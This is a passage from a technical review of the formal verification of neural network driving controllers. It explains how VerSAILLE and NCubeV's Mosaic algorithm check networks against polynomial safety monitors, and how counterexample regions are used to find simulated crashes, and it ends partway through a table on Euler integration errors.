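The envelope chooses an acceleration, but the highway network has three outputs, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the largest one determines the action, an operation known as argmax. Prebet and colleagues write this into the controller as comparisons:

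| Outputs | Action | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ ≥ y₂ and y₁ ≥ y₃ | Brake | Between −Bmax and −Bmin |
| y₂ > y₁ and y₂ ≥ y₃ | Idle | 0 |
| y₃ > y₁ and y₃ > y₂ | Accelerate | Between Amin and Amax |

Exactly one row applies to any three numbers. The mix of ≥ and > breaks ties toward the lower speed, so the car brakes if the network gives braking and idling the same score.

The new controller assigns arbitrary values to the three outputs, derives the acceleration from them and then tests it. When the controlled car is behind the other car, braking at Bmin or harder always passes the test. Any other acceleration must satisfy the three-case condition.

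Prebet and colleagues proved that the model of the three-output controller refines the old model, so they didn't have to repeat the safety proof. Refinement means that every state the new model can reach is also one the old model can reach, ignoring the values of the three outputs. If the old model never reaches a collision, neither does the new one. Because of this shortcut, the new controller's safety proof takes about a second.

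### Removing what the network never sees

ModelPlex and VerSAILLE turn this model into a query as before. The query initially contains six variables that are neither inputs nor outputs of the network. They are the current time, the other car's acceleration, the ego car's acceleration before and after the decision, and the stored decision time before and after the decision.

The six extra variables come from the invariant and the monitor. The invariant has to hold between decisions, so it depends on the time left and on what the cars are doing at that moment. The monitor compares the state before and after a decision, and the controller changes both the acceleration and the stored time. To answer the query in this form, a verifier would have to consider all possible values of these variables as well as all inputs.

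To eliminate these variables, Prebet and colleagues first state what they assume about the network's surroundings:

- The software turns the chosen action into the right acceleration: at least Bmin of braking for "brake", zero for "idle" and Amax for "accelerate".
- It stores the time of each decision correctly, and no more than T seconds pass between decisions.
- The ego car is behind the other car, by at least a car length.
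- The constants have the signs and order described above, and Amin equals Amax, as the case study specifies.

Under these assumptions, the query reduces to a short condition. Let D be the position difference xₒ − xₑ, and let S be the difference that braking requires:

S = L + vₑ²/(2Bmin) − vₒ²/(2Bmax)

The invariant then requires both speeds to lie between 0 and V, D to be at least L, and D to be greater than S. Inside it, there are only two ways to violate the monitor:

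- The network chooses "idle" although D ≤ S + vₑT.
- The network chooses "accelerate" although D ≤ S + (1 + Amax/Bmin)(vₑT + ½AmaxT²).

In the example with speeds of 30 and 20 m/s, the controller violates the condition if it chooses "idle" at a position difference above 55 m and up to 85 m, or "accelerate" above 55 m and up to 120 m. Braking is never a violation. The monitor printed in the paper looks longer because it keeps some alternatives for "accelerate" that can't occur, such as a car that accelerates yet stops within T seconds.

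KeYmaera X proved that the simplified query is equivalent to the original under the stated assumptions, so the simplification neither lets an unsafe network pass nor adds spurious counterexamples. However, the proof can't show that a particular program satisfies those assumptions. If the software mixes up two of the outputs, a network can pass the check and still cause a collision. The simulator's default configuration violated the first assumption because its "brake" action could make the car speed up.

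The simplified query also has a convenient form for a verifier because the network's outputs appear only in linear comparisons with one another. The condition is still polynomial, but its squares contain only the two speeds, which are inputs. In the cruise control model, the network's output was an acceleration and appeared inside a square.

### Cars three to five

The proof involves two cars, but the network's inputs can describe up to five. Car 1 is the ego car, car 2 is directly ahead of it, and cars 3 to 5 are further along the lane. Even if only car 2 matters for the ego car's safety, the inputs for cars 3 to 5 still affect the network's output, so the query must specify which values they can take.

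Prebet and colleagues assume that each of these extra cars (3, 4 and 5) is faster than the car directly behind it. They argue that the ego car has very little influence on crashes among the cars ahead, and that car 2 can avoid hitting a faster car 3, for example by emergency braking. A crash between cars 2 and 3 would be a problem for the proof because car 2 would stop much more abruptly than Bmax permits.

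The assumption excludes a lot of ordinary traffic. At the back of a traffic jam, the cars furthest ahead slow down first, so car 3 is slower than car 2, which may not yet have reacted. The query leaves out every such state, so a network could accelerate towards the jam in all of them and still pass.

The assumption about the order of the speeds also weakens the guarantee for long trips. The two-car proof shows that the invariant still holds at the next decision, but nothing shows that the speeds will still be in order. If car 3 brakes even for a moment, the network is in a state that nobody has checked. For a network that reads all five cars, a successful check would therefore cover a trip of any length, but only while the cars ahead keep to this order. The check of the first highway network involves only two cars, so it doesn't need the assumption. Prebet and colleagues present the assumption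 as provisional. A later query could drop it and check the excluded states too, but might find more violations.

### Other answers to the same case study

None of the other four papers in the conference proceedings has Event-B or ProB in its title, although both belong to the B tradition that the conference covers. Bombarda and colleagues mention Event-B only in connection with an earlier proof about distance formulas like those in the case study. They also describe an earlier shield that gives the agent the actions a ProB specification currently permits and lets it pick one. Such a shield restricts the network from outside and doesn't establish what the network would do on its own.

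Bombarda and colleagues take a similar approach with Asmeta, a toolset for Abstract State Machines. Their enforcer reads the agent's observations and its chosen action, and replaces the action if a rule requires it. The main rule uses the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe driving that the case study recommends. RSS assumes that the rear car accelerates fully for its whole response time before it brakes. With the example values, this gives a gap of 115 m between the bumpers, or a position difference of 120 m, which is the same as the dL threshold for accelerating. But the enforcer applies this distance whichever action the agent chooses. At a position difference of 100 m, it makes the car brake, while the dL monitor would also accept coasting. The enforcer is less strict than the monitor when the car is at top speed, because it then sets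 the acceleration in the formula to zero.

A model checker proved that one version of the enforcer brakes when the car ahead is too close, speeds up when it is far enough away, and otherwise leaves the agent's action alone. This shows that the rules work as written, but not that a car obeying them never crashes. The evidence on crashes comes from simulation, where Bombarda and colleagues counted 210 crashes in 400 runs without the enforcer and one in 800 runs with it. Adversarial agents, which were trained to crash, caused 200 of the 210, so the reduction is stronger evidence about them than about ordinary agents. The one crash with the enforcer happened on a three-lane road because the agent observes only the four closest cars ahead, and the nearest car in its own lane was not among them until too late.

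The most cautious version of the enforcer prevented all crashes on the single lane but made the ordinary agent almost useless. With one decision per second, the car covered an average of 80 metres in 100 seconds, compared with nearly a kilometre without the enforcer. The enforcer soon slowed the car so much that no car ahead was in view. The enforcer then turned off, and the agent slowed to a stop.

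Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, also check actions during the drive. The agent ranks its possible actions, and a model checker tries them in order until it finds one that can't break the safety rule before the next check. The rule requires the time to collision with every other car to stay at or above two seconds. Time to collision is normally the gap divided by the closing speed, which makes this a much weaker requirement than the dL invariant. A car at 30 m/s that is 25 m behind one at 20 m/s has a time to collision of 2.5 seconds, so it satisfies the rule at that moment, but the cars will collide if both then brake at 5 m/s². Tran and colleagues report that their method prevented collisions in simulations with little loss of driving efficiency, but it looks ahead only to the next check.

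Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025), in *On The Road Again (Safely)*, model the highway in Stark, a tool for analysing systems under uncertainty. The controlled car is driven by an agent within the Stark model instead of a trained network. They use statistical model checking to examine how well the agent's behaviour withstands disturbances. This method estimates properties from many random runs, so it can miss rare events, as other sampling methods can. The remaining paper treats RSS in a process algebra, a notation for systems that run in parallel, and judging from its title, it also concerns the driving rule and not a network. Of the five papers, only the one by Prebet and colleagues uses a verifier to check a trained network's own decisions.

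## Answering a polynomial query about a network

The query that VerSAILLE produces combines a network of up to a few hundred units with inequalities that contain squares. Linear verifiers can handle the units, and general arithmetic solvers can handle the squares. Teuber and colleagues use both kinds of tool in an algorithm called Mosaic, which NCubeV implements for ReLU networks. It has four steps:

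1. Add linear approximations of every polynomial inequality to the query, one stricter and one looser than the original, and keep the exact inequality as well.
2. Split the input space into tiles that don't overlap, with one linear query for each tile.
3. Pass these queries to nnenum, a linear verifier, and collect every region of inputs in which it finds a violation.
4. Test each region against the exact polynomials with an SMT solver, and discard the regions that contain no real violation.

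A rule simpler than the real monitor shows how this works. Let v be the closing speed (positive here, though the sign doesn't affect v²), p the gap, and y the network's braking in m/s², each between 0 and 100. Full braking, B = 100, takes v²/(2B) = v²/200 metres to bring the closing speed to zero. The rule requires full braking if the gap is shorter than this, and braking of at least 20 m/s² otherwise. The inequality p − v²/(2B) ≥ 0 separates the two cases and is also part of the cruise control invariant.

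### Adding approximations without losing the original

Teuber and colleagues illustrate the first step by approximating this inequality in two pieces. Their approximation requires a gap of at least 50 m at speeds above 50 m/s, and at least 12.5 m at speeds up to 50 m/s. These are the full-braking distances at the top of each speed range, so any state that meets this stricter condition also meets the exact inequality. A looser condition can use the distances at the bottom of each range instead. It requires a gap of at least 12.5 m above 50 m/s and no minimum gap at or below that speed, so any state that fails it also fails the exact inequality.

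At a closing speed of 60 m/s, full braking needs 18 m, and four gaps give these results:

| Gap (m) | Stricter condition (p ≥ 50) | Looser condition (p ≥ 12.5) | Exact inequality (p ≥ 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | met | met | met |
| 20 | not met | met | met |
| 15 | not met | met | not met |
| 10 | not met | not met | not met |

The approximations settle the matter at 60 m and at 10 m. They can't distinguish a gap of 20 m, which is long enough, from one of 15 m, which isn't. Only the exact inequality can, so Mosaic must not throw it away. Mosaic leaves the original query intact and adds two statements to it:

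stricter condition → exact inequality

exact inequality → looser condition

Both statements are true of every state in the permitted range, so the extended query has the same solutions as the original. The range must be bounded, because no finite number of straight lines can stay above v² at every speed. The cruise control query already limits gaps and speeds, which makes this step possible.

Sloping lines fit the curve much better than flat steps, though flat steps keep the arithmetic easier. If straight lines join the points of the curve at 0, 50 and 100 m/s, the stricter condition becomes p ≥ 0.25v up to 50 m/s and p ≥ 0.75v − 25 above it. At 60 m/s this requires exactly 20 m, so it certifies the 20 m gap but not one of 19 m. Of the states in this range of speeds and gaps that meet the exact inequality, the flat steps fail to certify 17.5 per cent and the sloping lines 2.5 per cent. Halving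 the width of the speed ranges would reduce the 2.5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

NCubeV computes its approximations with OVERT, an algorithm that Sidrane and colleagues published in 2022 for closed-loop verification. OVERT encloses a nonlinear function between two piecewise linear functions, expressed using maximum and minimum operations. Linear queries don't allow these operations, so NCubeV has to remove them. If the pieces of a function meet at a fixed value of one variable, such as v = 50, NCubeV writes the pieces as two alternatives. It lets the alternatives overlap slightly so that it can treat several nearby meeting points as one.

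Where the joint depends on several variables, NCubeV replaces the maximum of two linear functions with one linear function that is never smaller. This function is a weighted average of the two, shifted so that it equals each one at the point where that one exceeds the other by the most. In one dimension, for instance, the maximum of 0 and v − 50 between v = 0 and v = 100 becomes v/2. The bound is exact at both ends, but at v = 50 it gives 25 where the true value is 0. The replacement is safe, but it can lose some of the precision that OVERT provides.

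### One linear query for each tile

The extended query is still a formula with nested "and", "or" and "not". NCubeV first treats each inequality as a statement that is either true or false. A SAT solver then proposes which inequalities are true and which are false so that the whole formula holds. An arithmetic solver checks whether any numbers fit that proposal. For example, it would reject "p ≥ 50 is true and p ≥ 12.5 is false". Many SMT solvers use this procedure, which is called DPLL(T).

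Mosaic changes the order of the search. When it has found a combination that works, it fixes the linear inequalities that concern only the inputs. These define a tile, which Teuber and colleagues call an azulejo after the decorated tiles. An inner loop then collects all the output conditions that could amount to a violation within that tile and puts them into one query. The simplified rule needs five tiles:

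| Closing speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Is the gap at least v²/200? | Violation to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50 | 50 or more | yes | y < 20 |
| Above 50 | 12.5 to 50 | undecided | y < 100 |
| Above 50 | below 12.5 | no | y < 100 |
| Up to 50 | 12.5 or more | yes | y < 20 |
| Up to 50 | below 12.5 | undecided | y < 100 |

In the undecided tiles, the linear query must also cover the milder failure, because the rule may require full braking in part of the tile. If the network brakes at 30 m/s² in the state with v = 60 and p = 20, which lies in the second tile, the linear verifier will report a false violation. Mosaic keeps the exact inequality alongside each linear query for the last step.

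Ordinary DPLL(T) would produce a separate query for each combination of input and output conditions. That is wasteful because most of the work in a verifier such as nnenum is computing which outputs a set of inputs can lead to, which doesn't depend on the output condition. In a small example from Teuber and colleagues, seven unsafe combinations are spread over three input regions, so Mosaic passes on three queries instead of seven, and nnenum explores each region once.

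No state belongs to two tiles, because for any two tiles, one requires at least one inequality that the other excludes. NCubeV approximates before it splits to avoid such overlap. If it first split into the cases p ≥ v²/200 and p < v²/200 and then approximated each separately, both cases would have to include the whole undecided strip to be safe, and the verifier would explore the strip twice. With many polynomial inequalities, the duplicated work could grow exponentially.

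The real cruise control query produces 20 linear queries at OVERT's coarsest setting, each with up to ten alternative output conditions. When a network chooses the action with the largest output, the order of the other outputs is irrelevant, so NCubeV uses a single statement for "output i is the largest". Comparing the outputs in pairs would lead the SAT solver through their possible orderings, and the nine outputs in the aircraft benchmark have 362,880 of these.

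### Collecting the suspicious regions

For each tile, nnenum follows the set of inputs through the network layer by layer. If a unit is active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others, nnenum splits the set along the line where the unit switches. In each part that reaches the end of the network, every unit has a fixed state, so only a linear problem remains.

A verifier that only has to give a verdict can stop at the first violation, but NCubeV needs all of them, because a violation of the linear query may be spurious and a real one may lie elsewhere. Teuber and colleagues therefore run nnenum so that it lists every counterexample region. They also describe a loop that looks slower but works with any complete linear verifier. The loop takes a counterexample from the verifier and fixes every unit in its on/off state for that input, which gives the whole region where the same affine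 formula applies. It then excludes this region and runs the verifier again, until no counterexample is left. The loop must end because a network has only finitely many on/off patterns.

This second method means that Mosaic doesn't depend on nnenum, and a better linear verifier could take its place.

### Testing a region exactly

In the last step, an SMT solver receives the boundaries of one region, the network's affine formula in that region, and the tile's linear and polynomial constraints. It checks whether any state satisfies all of them.

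Suppose nnenum has reported a region with closing speeds v between 58 and 62 m/s and gaps p between 19.5 and 21 m, where the network brakes at y = v − 1.5p. At 60 m/s and 20 m the network brakes at 30 m/s², which looked like a violation in the undecided tile. But full braking from 62 m/s needs 19.22 m, so the gap is long enough everywhere in the region and the rule requires only 20 m/s². The network's weakest braking in the region is 26.5 m/s², so the solver finds no violation and NCubeV discards the region.

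If the same region extended down to gaps of 18 m, it would contain a real violation at 62 m/s and 18.5 m, where the gap is too short but the network brakes at only about 34 m/s². NCubeV would then keep the entire region, including the part where the network behaves correctly. The area of a counterexample region is therefore a poor measure of how many of its states are violations.

The test also works with the actual cruise control monitor. The two-unit example network brakes at 0.4c − 2 when only its second unit is active, where c is the closing speed. With B = 100 and T = 0.1, the monitor rejects this action in a state of the invariant exactly when

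200p ≥ c² and 200p − 19.6c − 2 ≤ (0.96c + 0.2)²

At 25 m/s, these inequalities hold for gaps from 3.125 m to about 5.39 m, which includes the violation found earlier at 5 m. The only parts of the network left in this formula are the numbers 0.4 and −2.

A network with 256 units would leave a formula with the same two unknowns, p and c, because it too is a single affine map on each region. The number of unknowns never exceeds the number of network inputs. A solver working with the entire network at once would also need the 256 on/off decisions and variables for the units' values.

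In the highway query, where only the speeds are squared, each comparison between two outputs becomes a linear inequality within a region. The exact test therefore involves a few polynomials that don't depend on the network.

### Why the answer is both sound and complete

Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic reports a piecewise linear network as unsafe if and only if some input in the permitted range leads to a violation. To show soundness, they follow a violation through the four steps. The added approximations don't change the query's solutions, so the violation still satisfies the query. The tiles and their constraints together are equivalent to the query, so the violation lies in one of the tiles. The linear verifier ignores the polynomial constraints, which can add violations but not remove any. Since nnenum lists regions that cover every violation of the linear query, one of them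 contains this violation. The violation also satisfies the exact constraints, so the SMT solver cannot rule out that region.

NCubeV is complete because every violation it reports is real and it always terminates. It reports a violation only when the SMT solver has found numbers that satisfy the exact constraints and the affine formula for a region. Within that region, the formula is identical to the network, so these numbers are an actual input and the network's actual output. The algorithm terminates because there are finitely many tiles and regions, and polynomial inequalities over the real numbers are decidable.

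The theorem assumes that the linear verifier is sound and complete. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports that many existing tools handle floating-point arithmetic incorrectly, and that some might declare an unsafe network safe as a result. If a rounding error makes the verifier miss a region, no later step will recover it, because the exact test examines only the regions that the verifier reports.

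Completeness can also fail for lack of time, because an algorithm that is certain to finish may still take far too long on a particular region. In the Zeppelin study, Teuber and colleagues stopped the SMT solver after four seconds per test. They obtained a list of all potentially unsafe regions, 72 of which came with a concrete counterexample. The list includes every unsafe region but may also contain false alarms. Building the approximations and searching for exact counterexamples were the slowest parts of that study.

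### The worst case

Let N be the number of ReLU units, I the number of inputs and M the number of inequalities in the query. The number of regions can double with every unit, so listing them can take time proportional to 2 to the power N. Solving polynomial inequalities is worse. For cylindrical algebraic decomposition, a general method that divides space into cells on which no polynomial changes sign, the running time can grow as 2 to the power 2^V, where V is the number of variables. Teuber and colleagues derive these bounds, with the degree of the polynomials held fixed:

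| Method | Worst-case running time |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | 2 to the power (M + N + 2^I) |
| Entire network in one polynomial formula | 2 to the power (M + 2^(N+I)) |

The larger cruise control network has 256 units and two inputs. Apart from M, the exponent is 260 for Mosaic and 2^258, a number with 78 digits, for the other method. Neither bound predicts a running time, since both leave out constant factors and describe the worst possible network. They do show how each method scales. Mosaic's bound is doubly exponential only in the number of inputs, which suits a controller that reads a few positions and speeds. For a network that reads camera images, with thousands of inputs, the bound would be too large to give any assurance.

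Teuber and colleagues' tests of six general solvers on this network support this. On both the unsafe original and a retrained version, Mathematica ran out of memory; dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT were still running after 12 hours; and Z3 and Z3++ returned "unknown". NCubeV reached a verdict on both within minutes. It also uses Z3 for exact tests, but it succeeds because it gives Z3 one region at a time instead of the whole network.

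Linear approximation alone did not make the general solvers fast enough either. Genin and colleagues developed a method for a simplified aircraft problem that encloses the curved condition in boxes and uses an SMT solver to check the network. When Teuber and colleagues applied it to the unsafe car-following network, it had not finished after 50 hours.

### How many queries the tiles save

The aircraft benchmark is a much harder test of the splitting step than car following. Its networks advise a pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, with a separate network for each previous advisory. Each network has six layers of 45 units. The queries contain up to 112 different inequalities, nested up to nine levels deep, and cover the situations where the other aircraft flies level.

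Teuber and colleagues compared NCubeV with a tool that simply rewrites the query as a long list of alternatives. They counted the combinations that the logical structure permits, and then how many remain once an arithmetic solver has removed the contradictory ones:

| Query | Combinations permitted by the logic | Combinations without contradictions | Queries from Mosaic | Checks by the arithmetic solver |
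|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 2,400 | 86 | 20 | 261 |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 | 11,400 |
| Aircraft, after "descend at least 1,500 ft/min" | 451 billion | 58,800 | 12,500 | 66,400 |
| Aircraft, after "strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min" | 39 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 | 78,500 |

The gap between 39 trillion and 19,000 combines two separate savings. Nearly all of the 39 trillion combinations are contradictory, and no network verifier would need to process them. A simple rewriting tool would still have to generate and reject them one by one, whereas Mosaic needs only 78,500 checks because it tests for contradictions while building each combination. It also records which groups of inequalities contradict each other, so it doesn't run into the same contradiction again.

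The other saving comes from grouping the output conditions by tile, which reduces 66,700 queries to 19,000, a factor of about 3.5. In the other rows the factor is between four and six. nnenum's workload depends on the number of queries after grouping.

The 39 trillion is also an upper limit. Teuber and colleagues counted solutions of the logical structure instead of running the rewriting tool, DNNV, which can't process polynomial conditions. They note that DNNV's rewriting rules might produce fewer alternatives. Even if a tool avoided 99.9 per cent of the combinations, 39 billion would remain, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact count.

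### What the exact test adds

NCubeV proved two of the eight aircraft networks safe for level flight. One of them, the network for the previous advisory "do not climb", passed only after the exact test ruled out false alarms. Teuber and colleagues conclude that an earlier method that used hand-made approximations could not have proved this network safe.

A tighter approximation might have removed those false alarms too, so the result doesn't prove that every approximate method would fail on this network. But nobody knows in advance how tight an approximation has to be. With the exact test, an engineer doesn't have to guess, because a poor approximation slows verification but doesn't prevent a proof.

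### Finer approximations don't always help

OVERT has a setting, N, that makes its approximations tighter as it increases. (It has nothing to do with the number of units.) One might expect every increase to leave fewer spurious regions. Teuber and colleagues tried three values on the unsafe network with four layers of 64 units, and also ran NCubeV without any approximations, so that nnenum saw only the constraints that were linear from the start:

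| Approximation | Spurious regions that the exact test removed |
|---|---|
| None | 5,658 |
| N = 1 | 1,889 |
| N = 2 | 5,604 |
| N = 3 | 1,306 |

The coarsest approximation, N = 1, removed two thirds of the false alarms before the exact test. N = 2 removed almost none, and N = 3 removed the most. The running time for this network rose from 87 seconds at N = 1 to 300 at N = 2, longer than with no approximation, then fell to 139 at N = 3. But for the retrained version of the same network, N = 2 was the fastest. For a smaller network with two layers, N = 1 was the fastest, and N = 3 was slower than using no approximation.

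Teuber and colleagues suspect two causes. A finer approximation has more pieces, so it creates more tiles and more queries. Their method of removing "maximum" and "minimum" can also make a finer approximation end up worse than a coarser one, as the example with v/2 suggests. They did not investigate further and used N = 1 for most of their analysis.

Each setting was run only once, so differences of a few seconds between settings mean little. The jump from 1,889 to 5,604 spurious regions is too large to dismiss this way. It supports the explanation that the approximation itself got worse, since more tiles alone wouldn't be expected to bring back nearly every false alarm. The verdict is the same at every setting because the exact test determines it, so an engineer can start at N = 1 and try other settings only if the check takes too long.

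### Other routes to nonlinear conditions

Teuber and colleagues cite two methods for nonlinear specifications that predate Mosaic, one of them by Qin and colleagues from 2019. Neither method is complete, and neither supports arbitrary polynomials or arbitrary logical structure. The code published with Mosaic is version 0.9 of NCubeV, from October 2024. In 2025, Prebet and colleagues wrote that classical verifiers and their common language still lacked both polynomial arithmetic and arbitrary logical structure.

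The new version of that language, VNN-LIB 2.0, is less of an obstacle. According to Roy and colleagues, version 1.0 already had the same logical and arithmetic operations, which seems to contradict Prebet's account. But version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and verifier developers had implemented incompatible variants of it, so in practice what a query could contain depended on the tool.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the language along with a set of "logics", which are named subsets of the language that a verifier may support. A verifier can also report its capabilities through a standard command, so an engineer could learn at the start that a tool handles only linear queries, rather than when it fails. The release includes query-reading software for several programming languages, including Julia, which NCubeV is written in. These features would make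 it easier to connect a tool such as NCubeV to newer linear verifiers.

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) presents OvertPoly, an algorithm that encloses nonlinear functions of several variables between flat-sided surfaces, as tightly as the user wants. In its experiments on closed-loop benchmarks, it performed better than CORA and OVERTVerify, a verifier built on OVERT. NCubeV has to use its crude replacement for the maximum when functions have several variables, so tighter enclosures might fix the erratic behaviour at N = 2, but this is untested in Mosaic's first step.

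Branch and bound could in principle handle a polynomial condition without an exact test, by repeatedly halving the range of speeds until linear bounds on v² are tight enough to decide whether the condition holds. Akinwande and colleagues use branch and bound for networks in a loop with nonlinear equations of motion, aiming to unify open-loop and closed-loop verification. They address nonlinearity in the system's motion over a fixed number of steps, rather than a polynomial condition that the network must meet at every decision.

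Unlike Mosaic, repeated halving is certain to end only if the network satisfies the condition with a margin. If the network meets a curved condition exactly at some point, the straight lines get closer and closer to the threshold there but never establish whether the condition holds. In car following, this can happen along the edge of the invariant, where the envelope allows a closing car only full braking. An exact solver can decide these cases because it works with the curve itself.

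The exact test works only if the condition is polynomial. Braking along a straight lane meets this requirement, but a model of a car that steers may contain sines and cosines, and no algorithm can decide every formula that combines real arithmetic with the sine function. Teuber and colleagues leave non-polynomial conditions to future work with other SMT solvers. Given valid linear bounds, Mosaic's first three steps would still produce a sound list of suspicious regions for such a model, but some false alarms might never be removed from it.

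## From counterexample regions to crash trajectories

If a network fails the check, NCubeV can list every region of inputs that contains a violation. The list covers single decisions, so it shows where the network chooses a forbidden action but not what happens afterwards. An engineer starts simulations from the listed regions to find out which violations end in a collision.

### What counts as a region

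Write g for the network and q for the query, so that q(z, x) holds if an input z and an output x together amount to a failure. A counterexample is an input z₀ for which q(z₀, g(z₀)) holds. Teuber and colleagues define its counterexample region as the largest polytope that contains z₀ and on which the network coincides with a single affine function.Since one violation is enough to put the whole polytope on the list, only a small part of a region may be at fault, as the two-unit example network shows. With the car-following monitor, B = 100 and T = 0.1, its four pieces behave as follows for gaps up to 100 m. Here c is the closing speed, and the last column gives the area that the violations occupy in the plane of gaps (in metres) and speeds (in m/s):

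| Active units | What the network does | Contains violations? | Area of the violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Holds its speed | Yes | 1.25 |
| First | Speeds up | No | 0 |
| Second | Brakes at 0.4c − 2 | Yes | About 615 |
| Both | Speeds up or brakes gently | No | 0 |

The network has two counterexample regions. The "neither" region is a triangle with an area of 50, and only 2.5 per cent of it violates the condition. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, for instance, holding that speed violates the condition only if the gap is between 12.5 and 62.5 cm.

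A complete list of counterexample regions covers every violation, so the network complies with the monitor in every state of the invariant outside those regions. But a trip that starts outside them isn't necessarily safe, because the car may later drive into one.

### Two ways to list every region

In their experiments, Teuber and colleagues used nnenum to follow the network's activation paths. In the example, the line where the gap equals 4c cuts the rectangle of gaps and speeds in two, and the line where c equals 5 cuts both parts again. The verifier then checks the affine formula for each of the four pieces.

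The other method calls a verifier repeatedly and excludes each region it has found. Leaving the linear approximations aside, it could run like this on the example:

1. The verifier returns a gap of 5 m at a closing speed of 25 m/s. Only the second unit is active there, so the region consists of all inputs with a gap of at most 4c and c above 5.
2. The next query excludes this region by requiring a gap above 4c or a c of at most 5. The verifier returns a gap of 0.5 m at 5 m/s, where neither unit is active.
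3. The next query excludes that region too. Only inputs with a gap above 4c remain, the verifier finds no violation among them, and the list is complete.

Each exclusion adds alternatives to the query, because an input lies outside a polytope if it violates at least one of its inequalities. A verifier that starts from scratch on each call also repeats much of its analysis. This doesn't matter with three calls, but the highway networks have more than ten thousand regions each.

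### Why a violation is not yet a crash

The safety proof implies that, within the physical model, any trip that starts inside the invariant and ends in a crash must include at least one forbidden action. The counterexample regions are therefore a good place to look for crashes.

However, a violation doesn't always lead to a crash. The monitor forbids an action if the worst case could then end in a collision, and the worst case may not happen. In the earlier highway example, the ego car is travelling at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 20 m/s, their position difference is 80 m, and both can brake at 5 m/s². Coasting for a second is a violation, and the cars collide if the car ahead brakes fully when the coasting starts.

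If the car ahead keeps its speed, the gap closes at 10 m/s, and the ego car needs only 10 m to match speeds, plus the 5 m for the length of a car. It could coast for almost 6.5 seconds and still avoid a collision by braking. By then it would have been outside the invariant for about four seconds, relying entirely on the other driver to keep the same speed.

The network's later decisions also matter, because it may coast once when it should have braked and then brake at the next opportunity. The next decision may also come sooner than the model's limit T, or the brakes may be stronger than the guaranteed minimum.

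In the car-following model, a forbidden action is less likely to end safely by luck, because the car ahead never changes its speed. If the follower keeps up a forbidden action for the full time T and is still closing in at the end, even full braking comes too late to prevent a collision.

The invariant contains every state that a car can reach under the envelope, but a particular network may visit only a few of them, and may never reach the one where the violation occurs. Both safety claims allow a trip to begin anywhere in the invariant, so a crash from any such start refutes the claim that the network is safe. Such a crash is weak evidence of how often the network would crash in ordinary traffic.

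### The procedure

Prebet and colleagues use the regions as starting points for simulated drives. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Take the region's representative input, a concrete state in which the network violates the condition.
2. Convert it into positions and speeds. The highway network reads scaled numbers, with positions divided by five times the top speed and speeds by twice the top speed. If the top speed is 40 m/s, a position difference of 80 m enters the network as 0.4.
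3. Place the cars in the simulator accordingly, and choose how the car ahead will behave.
4. Let the network drive, and record whether the cars collide.
5. Start again from the same state, but make the ego car brake throughout. If this prevents the collision, the network's decisions were to blame.

The first step requires a confirmed violation, but some regions on Teuber and colleagues' Zeppelin list had none. An engineer could still draw random states from them, but some of these regions may contain no violation.

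The rerun in the last step also tests the simulator. The representative input lies inside the invariant, and KeYmaera X has proved that braking from any state in the invariant prevents a collision. If the cars still collide, the simulator must differ from the model.

### Car following: a crash near 5 metres

Teuber and colleagues sampled starting states from the listed counterexample regions for the car-following network with four layers of 64 units. One of the resulting trajectories ends in a crash, which they trace to a wrong decision near p = 5 and v = −25, the state in the earlier braking example.

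They report that about 3 per cent of the network's inputs led to unsafe actions. Unlike a count of regions, this figure measures how much of the input space is unsafe, but they don't say which set of inputs the percentage refers to. The query covers a rectangle of gaps from 0 to 100 m and relative speeds from −200 to 200 m/s, and the invariant covers only about 47 per cent of that rectangle. If the 3 per cent refers to the whole rectangle, the network chooses a forbidden action in roughly 6 per cent of the states for which the guarantee is supposed to hold.

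Neither figure is a failure rate, because the states that a car passes through are not random points in a rectangle. If they were, a 3 per cent chance of a violation at each decision would mean about one violation every three seconds, at ten decisions a second. But each state depends on the one before it, and a following car that brakes early may never come near the edge of the invariant, where forbidden actions are most likely.

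### The two highway networks

Prebet and colleagues ran their simulations with two kinds of traffic. In the default setting, the car ahead accelerates and brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that researchers developed to study congestion. Cars driven by this formula rarely brake hard. In the other setting, the car ahead makes an emergency stop.

| | First network | Second network |
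|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2 layers of 256 units | 2 layers of 16 units |
| Cars covered by the query | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from the regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from the regions, car ahead braking | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The first network had looked safe in default traffic, with no crash in 1,000 runs. For these runs, Prebet and colleagues drew starting states from the simulator's own generator and kept only those inside the invariant. The 538 crashes happened in the same kind of traffic, so the difference must lie in the starting states. Braking would have prevented all 538. The paper plots one of these crashes, in which the network's car hits the car ahead within a few seconds but stays clear of it when the run is repeated with braking.

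When Prebet and colleagues tested the first network behind a car that brakes hard, with the ego car limited to its guaranteed minimum braking, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 ordinary runs. A tester who had thought to try an emergency stop would have found the fault within minutes, without a verifier. The network's training had included hardly any such stops, and it had learned to drive as if maximum braking power were available, although the specification guarantees only the minimum.

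The second network is the better argument for listing counterexample regions. Prebet and colleagues had trained it with frequent emergency stops and tested it in the right scenario, behind a braking car, yet 1,000 runs from random starting states produced none of the thousands of crashes in the table.

### Crashes that happened despite braking

For the second network, some reruns also ended in a collision even though the ego car made an emergency stop from the beginning, which is impossible according to the safety proof. This happened in 181 cases in default traffic and 40 cases behind a braking car.

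Prebet and colleagues traced these collisions to the way the simulator computes motion and named them Euler crashes. The dL model describes continuous motion, but the simulator advances in short steps. In its simplest form, Euler's method treats a car's speed as constant during each step and updates it at the end. A braking car slows down during the step, so the method moves it slightly too far each time. When a car brakes from speed v to a complete stop, with steps of h seconds, the total excess is vh/2.

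For cars at 30 and 20 m/s that both brake at 5 m/s², the effect on the required position difference is as follows:

| Calculation | Ego car's stopping distance (m) | Other car's stopping distance (m) | Position difference needed (m) |
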